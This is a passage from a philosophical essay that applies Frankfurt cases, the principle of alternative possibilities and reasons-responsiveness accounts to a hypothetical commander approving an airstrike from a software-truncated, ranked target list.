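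Now suppose she had begun to lean towards declining, and the system had forced her to decide on B. By Fischer's reasoning about the voter, she would not be responsible. The approval log would look the same in both cases, with the same target and perhaps the same time. An investigator would need a record of whether the implant had been active.

### How a real strike list differs

A real strike list limits what a commander can do, but it doesn't make her decide anything. It is like the locked room in John Locke's example, where a sleeping man is carried in and locked in with someone he longs to see. He wakes and stays gladly, not knowing that he can't leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes his staying, which was unavoidable, from his decision to stay. He could have decided to leave and tried the door, so a defender of PAP can hold him responsible for the decision but not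 for staying.

Adler is in a similar position in versions 1 and 2. The system prevents her from striking D, but she can still decide to hold fire or to demand a longer list, even if nobody can supply one in time. The list affects her thinking, because she can't choose a target she has never heard of, but hiding D from her doesn't make her choose B.

The list also leaves her free to approve A, B or C, or to decline, so "I had no other option" is literally false. She probably means that she had no better one. PAP as it stands doesn't excuse her for that, because it requires only that she could have done otherwise. Its defenders would have to add that an alternative counts only if it is good enough, or visible enough.

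The most important difference is that Black waits to see what Jones will choose, while the software always ranks and cuts the candidates before Adler sees them, whatever she is inclined to choose. We can stipulate that Black made no difference to what Jones did, but we can't assume the same about a strike list. In version 2 the display cut-off helped bring about Adler's choice, so Frankfurt's argument does not rule out the cut-off as an excuse.

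An experiment with this everyday kind of limit illustrates how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, software left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. Participants who could select only one action then felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt no less responsible than those with six.

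This result fits Frankfurt's view as well as it fits PAP, because for people with only one available action, the software both removed the alternatives and largely explained the choice. To distinguish the two views, an experiment would need a group for whom something removed the alternatives without influencing the choice. The people with one action also felt that they knew less and had less causal influence on the crash, and either feeling could have made them feel less responsible.

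Participants with two or more actions felt more responsible than those with one, although neither group could have chosen a safe action in the last emergency. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on the choice they appeared to have rather than on whether they could prevent the crash. How responsible people feel is only indirect evidence of how responsible they are, and these participants were online volunteers in a simulation, not officers approving strikes.

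If Frankfurt is right, a judge should not accept "I had no other option" as a sufficient excuse, even when it is true. The commander must also show that the lack of options was part of why she approved the strike. Frankfurt's own replacement for PAP is stricter, since it excuses a person only if she acted solely because she could not have done otherwise. A judge who keeps PAP will often reach the same verdict, because a commander who could really have declined had an alternative. But if declining was impossible in practice and the commander approved willingly, for reasons of her own, only PAP would excuse her.

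## Checking which alternatives the commander still had

Many philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion and hold that a person is responsible only if she had an alternative. A judge who agrees with them needs to know what Adler could have done instead of approving B, and which of those alternatives are relevant to her responsibility. She could have declined, which is relevant. She could also have sneezed, but being able to sneeze would not make her responsible for the strike.

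### Flickers of freedom

Jones could at least have avoided making his decision on his own. Fischer called such leftover alternatives "flickers of freedom", and several defenders of PAP think they are enough to save the principle.

Capes, one of them, describes a Jones who breaks a promise. On this view Jones is to blame for deciding on his own to break it, but not for deciding to break it, because he could not avoid that. He may deserve as much blame as he would without Black. Robert Kane, another defender of PAP, finds the distinction artificial. Capes answers that it follows from what we can reasonably expect of people. We could expect Jones not to make the decision on his own, but not expect him to escape Black.

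Fischer replied that an alternative must be robust, meaning it must help explain why the person is responsible for what he did. Cyr sets out the reasoning in *The Robustness Requirement on Alternative Possibilities*. Defenders of PAP value alternatives because they think alternatives give a person control. But if Jones had leaned the other way, a device would have taken over his brain. Fischer thinks it would be a kind of alchemy if Jones gained control from an alternative in which he does not act freely. Moya (2011), in *On the Very Idea of a Robust Alternative*, describes Betty, who lies to a friend while a neurosurgeon stands by to make her lie if necessary. Even if a blush would have prompted him to intervene, it would be ludicrous to say that Betty is responsible for lying because she could have blushed.

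Capes and Philip Swenson argue that Jones's flicker is robust. They describe Marla, who can't make up her mind about a party. At a given moment she has freely avoided deciding to go, although she never chose to avoid it. They think Jones would likewise freely avoid deciding on his own if Black's device cut in. Cyr answers that Marla knows what her options are, but Jones has no idea that he must either decide by himself or have a device decide for him. The second option is "not on his radar", and nobody could reasonably expect it to be. Cyr's answer is more convincing, because it is hard to see how Jones could freely take an option he had no way of thinking of.

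The dispute makes little difference in the implant version, where Adler approves B to get promoted. Capes would blame her for approving B on her own and Frankfurt would blame her for approving B, but she may deserve the same amount of blame either way. In version 4, where a second officer would approve B if she declined, she has much more than a flicker of freedom. The strike would still go ahead, but she would have refused freely and knowingly, without anyone taking over her mind, so an alternative can be robust even if taking it would not save anyone.

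### The sign that Black relies on

Black can leave Jones alone only if he can tell in time what Jones will decide, perhaps from a twitch in Jones's face. Kane, Widerker and Carl Ginet asked how such a sign is connected to the decision. *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing* (Hunt and Shabo, 2012) presents the three philosophers' argument as a dilemma.

If the sign, or whatever caused it, makes the decision inevitable, earlier causes determined what Jones decided. Incompatibilists think that nobody is responsible for a decision that earlier causes determined, so they will not agree that Jones is to blame. If the sign leaves the decision open, Jones could still have decided otherwise after it appeared, by which time Black had concluded that he need not act. So either Jones is not clearly responsible or he had an alternative, and the example does not refute PAP in either case.

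Fischer is willing to suppose that earlier causes determined Jones's decision. He says that even if Jones is then not responsible, Black is not the reason, since Black did nothing. Moya objects that the same causes would then both remove Jones's alternatives and produce his decision, whereas in Frankfurt's cases whatever removes the alternatives is not supposed to produce the decision.

Most of Frankfurt's defenders prefer to leave the decision open and remove the alternatives another way. In Derk Pereboom's example, Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction on a house purchase. He knows that he probably won't get caught and that he could plead ignorance if he did. He could decide against cheating only for moral reasons, and only if he first paid them a certain amount of attention. He can pay that much attention whenever he likes, but he might still decide to cheat. Unknown to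 Joe, a neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him decide to cheat as soon as he pays that much attention. He never does, and he decides to cheat on his own.

The device is triggered by a step that Joe would have to take before he could decide not to cheat, so it can work without any sign that he will cheat. Nothing determines his decision, because at any moment he could have started to think about the moral reasons. But he could not have decided to be honest, because the device would have intervened first. David Hunt independently devised a similar case in which Jones decides to kill Smith, who has insulted him. Jones could have decided against it only after considering sparing Smith, and Black would have intervened as soon as Jones considered it.

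Christopher Franklin and David Palmer point out that the device would need a moment to work, so Joe could have avoided deciding to cheat exactly when he did. Hunt and Shabo reply that we blame Joe for deciding to cheat on his taxes, not for when he decided, and that he could not have avoided deciding to cheat.

Other defenders of Frankfurt use cases with no sign or preliminary step. In another of Hunt's cases, something has blocked every neural pathway that could have led Jones to a different decision, but his thinking happens to take the one open path and never runs into a block. Alfred Mele and David Robb imagine that Black has started a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a set time unless Jones makes it himself at that time. Jones does, so the process never takes effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main worry about such cases is that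 a brain with only one open path may be no different from one in which earlier causes determine the decision.

Pereboom's case is harder to dismiss, but Joe could still have thought about the moral reasons. The same would be true of Adler if she could bring herself to decline only after picturing the people who live beside B, and the implant would take over as soon as she pictured them. Suppose she thinks about her promotion instead and approves B. It seems right to blame her, but a defender of PAP can say that she is to blame because she could have thought about those people. Whether that counts as an alternative to approving the strike depends on what makes an alternative robust.

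Nothing in a real strike list detects signs of what a commander is about to decide, so the dilemma objection to Frankfurt cases does not show which options she had. The objection matters to a judge only because, if it succeeds, those cases have not refuted the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP).

### Skills, and ordinary circumstances

Some philosophers, including Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, argue that Jones kept the ability to do otherwise in the sense that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tim, who is stranded in the wilderness without a car. He still has the skill of driving, which is a general ability, but he can't drive now. Since Black never interferes, Jones keeps all his general abilities, including the ability to choose the other candidate. If PAP requires only a general ability, Jones satisfies it.

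Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, argues for a similar conclusion using a bet. Black wants his friend, who always bets on heads, to win. Each morning he predicts how that evening's toss will land. If he foresees tails, he rigs the coin to land heads, and if he foresees heads, he does nothing. One day he foresees heads and leaves the coin alone, and it lands heads. The other player lost fairly, since the coin had an even chance of landing tails. It *could* have landed tails on that toss, even though it never *will* while Black is around. Vihvelin says the same of Jones, who will never defy Black but could have chosen otherwise whenever Black did not intervene.

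Vihvelin and her critics disagree about whether to take Black's plans into account when we ask what Jones could have done. Vihvelin looks at Jones as he was, with nobody interfering. Critics reply that PAP was always meant to be about what a person can do in his actual circumstances, which for Jones include Black. The critics' reading is more useful for a judge. Adler can read a row of figures and press a button, so she has the general ability to choose a target like D. But D is not on her screen, just as Tim has no car, and it would be absurd to blame her for not choosing D merely because she has the skill.

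Vihvelin and Fara need not blame her for that, because a general ability is only one requirement for responsibility, and her ignorance of D may excuse her. But under their version of PAP, a short list will hardly ever excuse a commander. Their version is more relevant to whether she could decline, because an officer who has never learned how to refuse a strike, or who panics whenever a superior is waiting, may lack even the general ability to do so.

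Another proposal is to concede that Frankfurt refuted PAP but keep it for ordinary circumstances, much as engineers still use Newton's physics, since few judges will ever face a case involving a neurosurgeon like Black. One reply is that some counterexamples are fairly ordinary, such as the driving lesson with dual controls. A better reply is that if a person can ever be responsible without having alternatives, then alternatives are not what makes people responsible, even if responsible people usually have them.

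A judge can still use the restricted principle as a rule of thumb, but it is unreliable when a commander chooses from a short list. Staff have always narrowed commanders' options, so Adler's situation is ordinary in that respect. It is less common for a screen to show a decline button that doesn't stop the strike. We usually assume that a person who agrees to something could have prevented it by refusing. A judge who can't assume that has to ask what refusing would have achieved.

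### The locked room and the short menu

Locke describes a man who wakes in a locked room and gladly stays. Vihvelin calls whoever locked him in a conditional intervener, because the lock stops the man only if he starts to leave. A jailer ready to slam an open door would be another. The man keeps some freedom, because he can still start to leave however many locks a conditional intervener adds. A counterfactual intervener acts earlier, on a sign such as a blush, before the person has begun to choose.

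In an example of Frankfurt's that Capes discusses, Stanley keeps perfectly still, and somebody has arranged to paralyse him if he shows any inclination to move. Fischer thinks that if something important depends on Stanley's moving, he could be to blame for not moving, although he could not have moved. Capes thinks he would be to blame only for not seriously considering moving and not trying to move.

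A fixed menu works like the lock. Adler could have tried to enter the coordinates of a target that was not on her screen, though the system would have rejected them. Even if the decline button did nothing, she could have pressed it, called her superior or approved nothing.

Vihvelin holds Locke's man responsible both for deciding to stay and for staying, because he stayed as a result of a choice he could have avoided. She compares him to John Wilkes Booth, who would be responsible for Lincoln's death even if a second assassin had been waiting in case he failed. By that reasoning, the waiting officer in version 4 would not relieve Adler of responsibility for the deaths at B. A judge who separates the man's decision to stay from his staying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, could hold Adler responsible for approving the strike and possibly for nothing more.

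The comparison with the room doesn't hold for D. The man in the room knows that people leave rooms, so he can decide to leave even though the door won't open. Adler can't decide on D because she doesn't know it exists. She could at most decide to look for something better than B.

### Knowing about the alternative

Suppose a fault in Adler's software would have cancelled the strike if she had pressed the F7 key. She could have pressed it, but she had no idea what it would do. Nobody would blame her for the strike on the grounds that she could have pressed F7.

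Pereboom's definition of a robust alternative, which Cyr quotes from a 2014 book, rules out such cases. To be robust, an alternative to a wrong act must meet two conditions.

1. The person could have voluntarily done something else, or refrained from acting, and would have been blameless as a result.
2. She was "cognitively sensitive" to the fact that she could do this, and to the fact that she would then be, or would likely be, blameless.

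A person can be cognitively sensitive to a fact without fully knowing it, but must have a roughly accurate grasp of it. The definition draws on what Pereboom calls the "off the hook" intuition. If we blame someone for lying, we assume that she could have told the truth, that she knew she could, and that she would have done nothing wrong if she had.

Joe's only alternative, thinking hard about the moral reasons, fails this test. If he had thought hard about them, the device would have forced him to decide to cheat, and he would not have been to blame. But he didn't know about the device, so he could not have seen that thinking hard would clear him of blame. As far as he knew, he could avoid blame only by deciding not to cheat, which he could not do. Pereboom concludes that Joe is blameworthy although he had no robust alternative.

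If Adler had no way to open the full list, D fails the first condition, because she could not choose it. If she had a button that opened the list but thought that the three targets on her screen were the only ones, she could have reached D, but D fails the second condition. She didn't know that she could avoid three deaths by pressing the button, any more than she knew about the F7 key. So an investigator who finds the button in the software has not yet found an alternative that makes Adler blameworthy. He also has to find out what she had learned about it. (If her training should have told her that the screen shows only the top three, her ignorance may be her own fault.)

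Declining usually passes the test. Adler can see the decline button, and if she thinks the strike is wrong, she knows she would not be to blame for a strike she refused to approve. She might wrongly believe that declining will stop the strike, but she would still understand that she can refuse. Declining may not pass the test for an officer who has only 20 seconds for each target. He can press the button in time, but he may not have time to notice any reason to press it, in which case he can hardly understand that declining would spare him blame.

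Pereboom's definition may be too strict. Moya points out that blame comes in degrees, and that we also care about alternatives that would have reduced a person's blame without removing it. Suppose no strike was justified, and Adler approved A, with six expected deaths, when she could have approved B, with three. Approving B would still have been wrong, so it is not a robust alternative in Pereboom's sense. But a judge would surely count her choice of the strike expected to kill twice as many people against her.

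Kittle (2018) argues in *When is an alternative possibility robust?* that keeping one's options open can count as a robust alternative. Suppose Pete has to choose his meal for a gala dinner in advance. He knows of only one dish, a stuffed butternut squash, and to see the others he would have to find his invitation and log in to a website. He orders the squash at once. Kittle thinks Pete had a robust alternative because he could have looked at the menu first without committing himself to anything, whatever he chose afterwards. On Pereboom's definition, looking at the menu would not have been enough, because Pete could have looked and still ordered the squash.

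Adler would be in Pete's position if she knew that the system held more targets and that she had time to ask for them. By Kittle's standard, asking for the full list would then be a robust alternative to approving B immediately, even though she could not know that the list contained D. She would have to believe that asking would keep her options open, so the standard doesn't support blaming an officer who thinks her list is complete. Kittle also suggests that she must be able to act for the sake of keeping her options open. Stopping to scratch an itch would also delay her decision, but it would be a robust alternative only if she could do it to give herself more time.

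Hunt and Shabo prefer a stricter standard, under which the step must be a means to acting differently. Their example is Jack, a smoker who can quit only by joining a 12-step programme. His friend Mack would secretly give him a pill to stop him quitting, but joining is still a robust alternative to continuing to smoke, because Jack would be joining in order to quit. An officer who asks for more targets to avoid the deaths at B resembles Jack, while one who asks because she likes to see everything before she decides is closer to Pete. If the commander knew that the list went on, had time to open it and already doubted the strike, she had an alternative to approving B at once under either standard, so a judge need not settle which is right.

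### "What should she have done instead?"

A judge can ask anyone who blames Adler what she should have done instead, which is Widerker's question. Naming another target does not answer it, because she could not select D, and B was the best of the three on her screen.

A critic's best answer to Widerker's question is that the commander should have declined all three. If she could have declined and the ammunition was not worth three deaths, that answer is good and the question does not excuse her.

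But declining can also lead to deaths. Suppose that if nobody destroys the ammunition, the enemy may use it that morning to shell a town, in an attack that would kill ten civilians. If the shelling is certain, Adler can save ten people by approving a strike that is expected to kill three. If its probability is *p*, declining leads to 10*p* expected deaths, which equals the three expected at B when *p* is 30%. At 10%, declining leads to one expected death, and the critic can still say that she should have declined. At 80%, it leads to eight, and the critic would be asking her to let more people die than the strike is expected to kill.

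These figures don't settle the matter, because many people think killing civilians is worse than failing to stop somebody else from killing them. On that view, Adler should need a probability well above 30% before she approves B. But unless killing civilians is always wrong, declining all three stops being reasonable above some probability.

Above that point Adler is not to blame, because nobody could reasonably have expected her to decline. PAP does not excuse her, since she could have declined. Widerker's reasoning therefore excuses some people whom PAP does not, as Widerker recognised. Capes makes a related point about Sandy, the swimmer from the earlier example, who later finds 20 children drowning and can't reach them all. We can expect her only to save as many as she can. Similarly, if striking B was the best of Adler's options, we can't fault her for not doing what only D would have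 made possible.

In another paper, Moya argues that a judge should first ask whether the person should have done what she did, and only if the answer is no ask whether she could have done otherwise. With this order, an investigator doesn't need to work out which buttons worked if the strike was the right choice. Nor can a commander treat the downsides of declining alone as proof that she had no choice, because they have to be weighed against the deaths the strike would cause.

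If declining would not have stopped the strike, a critic can't say that Adler should have prevented it, but he can still say that she should have refused to approve it. If refusing would only have kept her from taking part, he must explain why she should have refused when it would have saved nobody. The usual explanation is that she should not take part in a wrong, even one that will happen without her.

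Widerker no longer thinks that his question saves PAP. In *A defense of Frankfurt-friendly libertarianism*, he defends an account of blame on which, as Frankfurt held, an act is not excused merely because it was unavoidable. The question is still useful to a judge, because to answer it, whoever blames a commander must name something that she could and should have done.

The table below assumes that declining was right, that Adler could see this, and that she approved B for her own reasons. Declining is "only nominal" here if she can press the decline button but the strike will go ahead anyway.

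| Position | Declining was real | Declining was only nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: no alternative needed | To blame for approving B and for the attack | Not excused merely because the attack was unavoidable |
| Capes: she must have been able to avoid exactly what we blame her for | To blame for approving B and for the attack | To blame for approving B, but not for the attack as such |
| Kane and Ginet: she must have been able to decide otherwise | To blame for her decision | To blame for her decision, because she could have decided to decline |
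| PAP with Pereboom's test for alternatives | To blame if she understood that declining would clear her | To blame for approving B if she understood that refusing would clear her of that |
| Vihvelin: she must have been free to choose otherwise | To blame for approving B and for the attack | To blame for both, because the attack followed from a choice she could have avoided |
| PAP for ordinary circumstances only | To blame for approving B and for the attack | To blame for approving B; excused for the attack only if such a screen counts as ordinary |
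| Widerker's question | To blame, because she should have declined | To blame for approving B, but nobody can say that she should have prevented the attack |

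## Checking whether the limit explains the choice

Frankfurt's argument applies only when the limit that removed a commander's alternatives was idle, meaning that it "could have been subtracted from the situation" without changing what she did or why. If the limit helped bring about her choice, it was active, and she may still cite it as an excuse.

Kaiserman's *Alternative possibilities in context* gives two cases that differ only in whether Ann's kleptomania explains why she steals Cecilia's bag. In the first, the kleptomania causes the theft. In the second, Ann decides to steal the bag for her own reasons, but if she had decided not to, her latent kleptomania would have produced an irresistible desire and she would have stolen it anyway. Ann has the same disorder and no alternative in both cases, but she seems blameworthy only in the second, where she acts for her own reasons.

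A defender of PAP can try to build this difference into the meaning of "could". Joseph Campbell proposed that when we ask what a person could have done, we may ignore anything that played no causal part in what she did. Ann could then have left the bag alone in the case where her disorder had no effect on her choice, and PAP gives the right answer in both cases. Kaiserman replies that we could equally claim that only people who can walk on Mars are bachelors, and then define "can" so that only unmarried men qualify. The claim would be true, but we would learn nothing about bachelors from it. In practice, both views require a judge to find out what caused the choice.

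### What "only" adds

Frankfurt proposed replacing PAP with the principle that a person is not morally responsible for what he did if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. He considered leaving out "only" and decided against it. To see what difference the word makes, suppose Adler could not have avoided approving B and knew it. The table shows when each principle would excuse her.

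| Principle | Having no alternative played no part in her choice | It moved her together with reasons of her own | It was all that moved her |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | Excuses her | Excuses her | Excuses her |
| She did it because she could not have done otherwise | Does not excuse her | Excuses her | Excuses her |
| She did it only because she could not have done otherwise | Does not excuse her | Does not excuse her | Excuses her |

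Frankfurt briefly defends the stricter wording. He thinks that when people say "I did it because I had to", we also take them to mean that they had no other motive, and in particular that they didn't do it because they really wanted to. An officer who approved B partly to win a promotion would mislead us if she said she did it because she had to.

He also notes that if earlier causes determined everything we do, the looser principle would excuse everyone. Many philosophers think that nobody could then do otherwise, so everyone would act as they did because they could not have done otherwise. With "only" in the principle, a person can still be responsible if she acted because she really wanted to.

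However, wanting to carry out a strike does not by itself make someone responsible for it. Suppose Adler would have been glad to destroy the ammunition but approved B only because she believed she had no alternative. Frankfurt's principle excuses her, because her wish played no part in what she did.

In lecture notes on Frankfurt's paper, Richard Holton asks what happens if whatever removes a person's alternatives does so by changing her desires. If an implant made Adler crave the strike, she would approve B because she wanted to, and the principle as worded seems not to excuse her, which is surely wrong. A judge who uses the principle should therefore count a reason as the commander's own only if the limit did not produce it.

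### Taking the limit away

Frankfurt's idea of subtraction can serve as a test. If the commander would have made the same choice for the same reasons without the limit, with her values and her information about the options on her screen unchanged, then the limit probably doesn't explain her choice.

We have to keep Adler's values fixed, because otherwise we would be imagining a better or worse officer. We also have to say which limit we are removing. Removing the display cut-off would show her all 12 candidates, while removing the four-minute deadline would give her longer to think about the three she was shown. She might still have chosen B in one case but not in the other.

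The check should also cover her reasons as well as her choice. Suppose the screen had shown only B, and Adler, who was tired, had approved it because it was the only row. With 12 rows she would have had to compare them, and she might still have settled on B. In that case her choice would have been the same, but the short list would still explain her reason for making it.

Version 2 gives a clear result. If D had been on the screen, Adler would have chosen it, so the cut-off was active.

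In Version 1, Adler would still have chosen B if she had been shown D, but she would have had to reject D because of the delay. The delay played no part in her actual thinking, so removing the cut-off would have changed her reasons a little. However, her actual reasons for preferring B to A and C would have been just as good with D on the screen, and she would still have acted on them. It seems fair to call the cut-off idle, because Adler can't say that a longer list would have led her to spare anyone.

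By Frankfurt's argument, she can't use the cut-off as an excuse, but it doesn't follow that she is to blame for valuing 15 minutes above three lives. Although she would have made that trade if she had seen D, she never faced that decision.

The test can also mislead when two causes were each enough to produce the choice. Suppose a general gives Adler an order to approve B that she could not have defied. She approves it partly because of the order and partly because she has compared the figures and thinks B is best. The figures alone would have led her to approve B, so the judge could wrongly conclude that the order had no influence. Even so, the order doesn't excuse her under Frankfurt's principle, since she did not act only because of it.

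In other cases there may be no fact about what the commander would have done. Suppose Adler would have been torn between D's lower death toll and B's speed, and her decision could have gone either way. Perhaps she had an even chance of choosing D, but we can't say that she would have chosen it, so she fits neither version 1 nor version 2.

*Irrelevant alternatives and Frankfurt counterfactuals* (Nelkin 2004) examines claims of the form "he wouldn't have done otherwise even if he could have." Some philosophers make such claims about people whose actions were determined by earlier causes, and Nelkin points out that we then have to compare worlds with different laws of nature. A judge who imagines a longer screen doesn't have to compare such worlds, but still has to work out from Adler's values what she would have done, and her values may not always settle it.

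A judge could learn from a log that the implant never switched on, but a display cut-off operates every time, so the same check can't establish that it made no difference. When the test is inconclusive, the judge can still ask why she chose as she did among the options she saw. Whatever she would have done about D, she preferred B to A because B meant three deaths instead of six.

### Why B, and why not D

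In version 2, Adler can cite the cut-off, but Frankfurt's replacement principle doesn't excuse her, because she didn't make her choice only because of it.

Adler's defender can say that the missing row explains what we object to. If an officer had seen both targets and struck B, we would condemn her for letting three people die to save fifteen minutes. Adler was not willing to do that. She would have waited, and only the cut-off stopped her from acting on her concern for civilians.

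A critic can answer that Adler knew how many deaths to expect at B and still approved it over A, C and holding fire, all of which she knew she could choose. The critic can add that almost every choice depends on the absence of something better. A family buys a house partly because no nicer one was for sale, but the purchase is still their own decision. If the lack of a better option were always an excuse, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

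Both are right, because they are explaining different things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives the example of warm air, which may explain why it is raining rather than snowing, but not why it is raining rather than dry. Similarly, the cut-off explains why Adler struck B rather than D, while the civilian estimates explain why she struck B rather than A.

Some philosophers think that freedom and responsibility also depend on what an act is compared with. The encyclopedia discusses Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of Al, an alcoholic who drinks whisky at eight one evening. Al may have been free to drink whisky rather than wine, and at eight rather than nine, but not free to drink whisky rather than something non-alcoholic. On this view, the question of whether Al drank freely is incomplete until we say what we are comparing his drinking with.

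Reasons can work in the same way. Snedegar (2013) observes in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion* that a friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake. The estimate of three deaths at B is a reason to strike B rather than A, but a reason against striking B when the alternative is D.

On a contrastive account, then, Adler is responsible for striking B rather than A, C or nothing, but not for striking B rather than D. A defender of PAP may say that this is just PAP applied to one pair of options at a time, since she could not choose D. A follower of Frankfurt can reach the same verdict for a different reason. In version 2, the cut-off, rather than any judgment of hers, explains why she chose B over D.

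This verdict clears her of the accusation that she sacrificed three people to save 15 minutes, but it leaves open whether she should have held fire.

Critics of contrastive accounts ask who decides which comparison counts. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that no comparison is uniquely relevant and that we should suspend judgment about claims that don't specify one. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, defends the rival view that conversational context supplies the comparison, but considers the two positions quite close. Neither view gives a judge much guidance, since Adler's lawyer will want to compare the choice with D and the prosecutor will want to compare it with declining.

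A badly chosen comparison can also make a terrible act look good. According to the encyclopedia, a contrastive account of obligation implies that you ought to burn down your neighbour's house while she is at work rather than while she is inside. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't justify burning down the house. Similarly, Adler doesn't deserve credit for sparing three people by choosing B over A if she should have struck neither. When lives are at stake, a judge should always include declining to strike among the comparisons.

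Others reject the whole approach and insist that Adler either is or isn't responsible for the strike. The families of the dead may well feel this way, and the encyclopedia concedes that a contrastivist can say little to someone who simply denies the central claim. But a judge who asks Widerker's question is already using contrasts, without having to adopt the theory. (Jonathan Schaffer has developed a contrastive account of causation in law, which the encyclopedia thinks leads naturally to a contrastive view of legal responsibility.)

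### How a list directs attention

A ranked list affects a commander every time she reads it, because she thinks about the targets it shows her, whereas Black may never act. The list is therefore part of what philosophers call the actual sequence, the events that in fact led to her choice. This is true even in version 1. Omitting D made no difference there, but Adler considered B only because the list displayed it.

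Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, discuss the recommender systems that filter and rank content on online platforms. People can focus on only a few things at once, and they have to focus on something to act, so a system that directs their attention influences what they do without forcing them. Schuster and Lazar argue that we can morally judge what people attend to, how much, in what way, and why. Their example of someone who attends to the right thing but not enough is a swimmer who notices a child struggling in shallow water but is so intent on his lap time that he responds slowly.

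A commander could make the swimmer's mistake by studying the military values and only glancing at the column of expected deaths. The screen's design might make this more likely, for instance by printing the values in larger type. But Schuster and Lazar point out that attention is partly under our control. An alarm can catch someone's attention, and a person who expects it can also listen for it. Adler could have made a habit of reading the deaths first, so a badly designed column would excuse her less than the missing row for D, which she could not have found however carefully she read the screen.

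This kind of influence can occur without anyone intending it. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, describes Alice, who scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two, for a band she vaguely likes. The site's algorithm placed it there because users like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. Graff argues that this may not count as manipulation on the usual definitions, because perhaps nobody intended to influence Alice that way, but that it still threatens her autonomy. In Graff's view, autonomous people can act for good reasons, and the reasons they act on fit their wider commitments and plans.

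Adler's list is less worrying than Alice's feed in one respect, because military value and expected deaths are good reasons for choosing among targets, and presumably ones she already cares about. The list would be more worrying if engineers had trained the software to put first whatever officers had approved most often. Its rankings would reflect what commanders tend to accept, as Alice's feed reflects what users tend to click.

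The test of removing the limit also has a problem when the list affects what Adler notices. Suppose she strikes B because she read in a note beside B on the list that the ammunition there will supply an attack on a hospital. Without the list, she would never have thought of the hospital, so we can't remove the list and ask whether she would have acted for the same reason.

A judge shouldn't conclude that the reason wasn't really hers, since people get most of their reasons from outside, from colleagues, newspapers and staff briefings. The judge should ask whether she weighed the hospital against the three deaths once she knew about it, or simply went along with whatever the note suggested. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, make a similar point about recommender systems. A system can help people with limited time choose in line with their own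 goals by removing irrelevant options, but it can also get past their defences and steer them towards somebody else's goals.

So it is better to test particular features of a list than the list as a whole. To find out whether the ranking swayed Adler, we can imagine the same three rows in a different order. The software ranked A and B above D. If A was at the top of her screen, she passed over it to choose the row with fewer deaths, which is some evidence that the order did not determine her choice. If she had approved A, we would have to ask whether she would still have approved it with B at the top. If a commander would approve whichever target came first, her choice depends on the ranking alone.

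## Testing whether the commander was sensitive to reasons

An officer who approves whichever target is first on the list isn't responding to any of the information about the targets. She would have approved a hospital if the software had put one in the top row. It seems wrong to judge her the same way as an officer who compared the figures, even if both approved B and neither had an alternative. Frankfurt's argument doesn't explain the difference, because it concerns what fails to excuse people and leaves open what makes them responsible. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, work out how sensitive to reasons the process behind a choice has to be for someone to be responsible for it.

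### Guiding a car that can only turn right

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, distinguishes guidance control, which Sally had in the dual-control car, from regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise. A driver whose car works normally usually has both. If a sneeze or a seizure had sent the car to the right, Sally would have lacked even guidance control.

In versions 1 to 3, Adler has both kinds of control over whether to approve B, because she can approve or decline. In the implant version she has only guidance control, and only while the implant stays off. Fischer thinks guidance control is enough for responsibility, provided the person also knows enough about what she is doing.

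On his and Ravizza's definition, a person has guidance control of an act when it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" means only the way the act came about, such as ordinary deliberation. What counts as the same mechanism and what makes it her own are separate questions. For now we can suppose that Adler reads her screen, weighs the information and decides.

### How sensitive is sensitive enough?

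A person is strongly reasons-responsive if, whenever she had sufficient reason to do something else, she would recognize the reason, choose accordingly and act on her choice. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a weak-willed shoplifter who knows he shouldn't steal and steals anyway. He is plainly responsible even though he isn't strongly responsive. Requiring strong responsiveness for moral responsibility would excuse him and everyone else who knowingly does wrong.

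A person is weakly reasons-responsive if she would recognize and act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible scenario. The same paper imagines a shoplifter who could resist stealing only if a teenager in the café next door were reading the novel *Ham on Rye*, which he would take as a reason not to steal. He meets the weak standard, but this strange sensitivity hardly seems to make him responsible.

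The moderate standard lies between these two. It demands more of a person's ability to recognize reasons (receptivity) than of her ability to act on them (reactivity). *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) sets out its two conditions, both of which assume that the same kind of mechanism operates throughout.

1. Regular receptivity: there are possible scenarios in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognizes it. These scenarios form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
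2. Weak reactivity: in at least one such scenario, she does otherwise for that reason.

Todd and Tognazzini explain the pattern with a concert ticket that you buy for $50. If the ticket had cost $5 million, you would have seen that this was too much. But if you would not have seen that $6 million was also too much, and could not sensibly explain why, you don't really grasp how prices count as reasons. Fischer and Ravizza propose checking for such gaps with an imaginary interview, in which an outsider asks the person about real and hypothetical situations. The outsider need not share the person's values, but must be able to see how her answers fit together, given what she wants and believes. The pattern must also be somewhat grounded in reality.

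Reactivity is much easier to satisfy than receptivity, and the reason a commander acts on need not be moral. An officer who sees that civilian deaths count against a strike, but who would decline one only to protect her career, meets both conditions. That seems right, since her selfishness does not excuse her.

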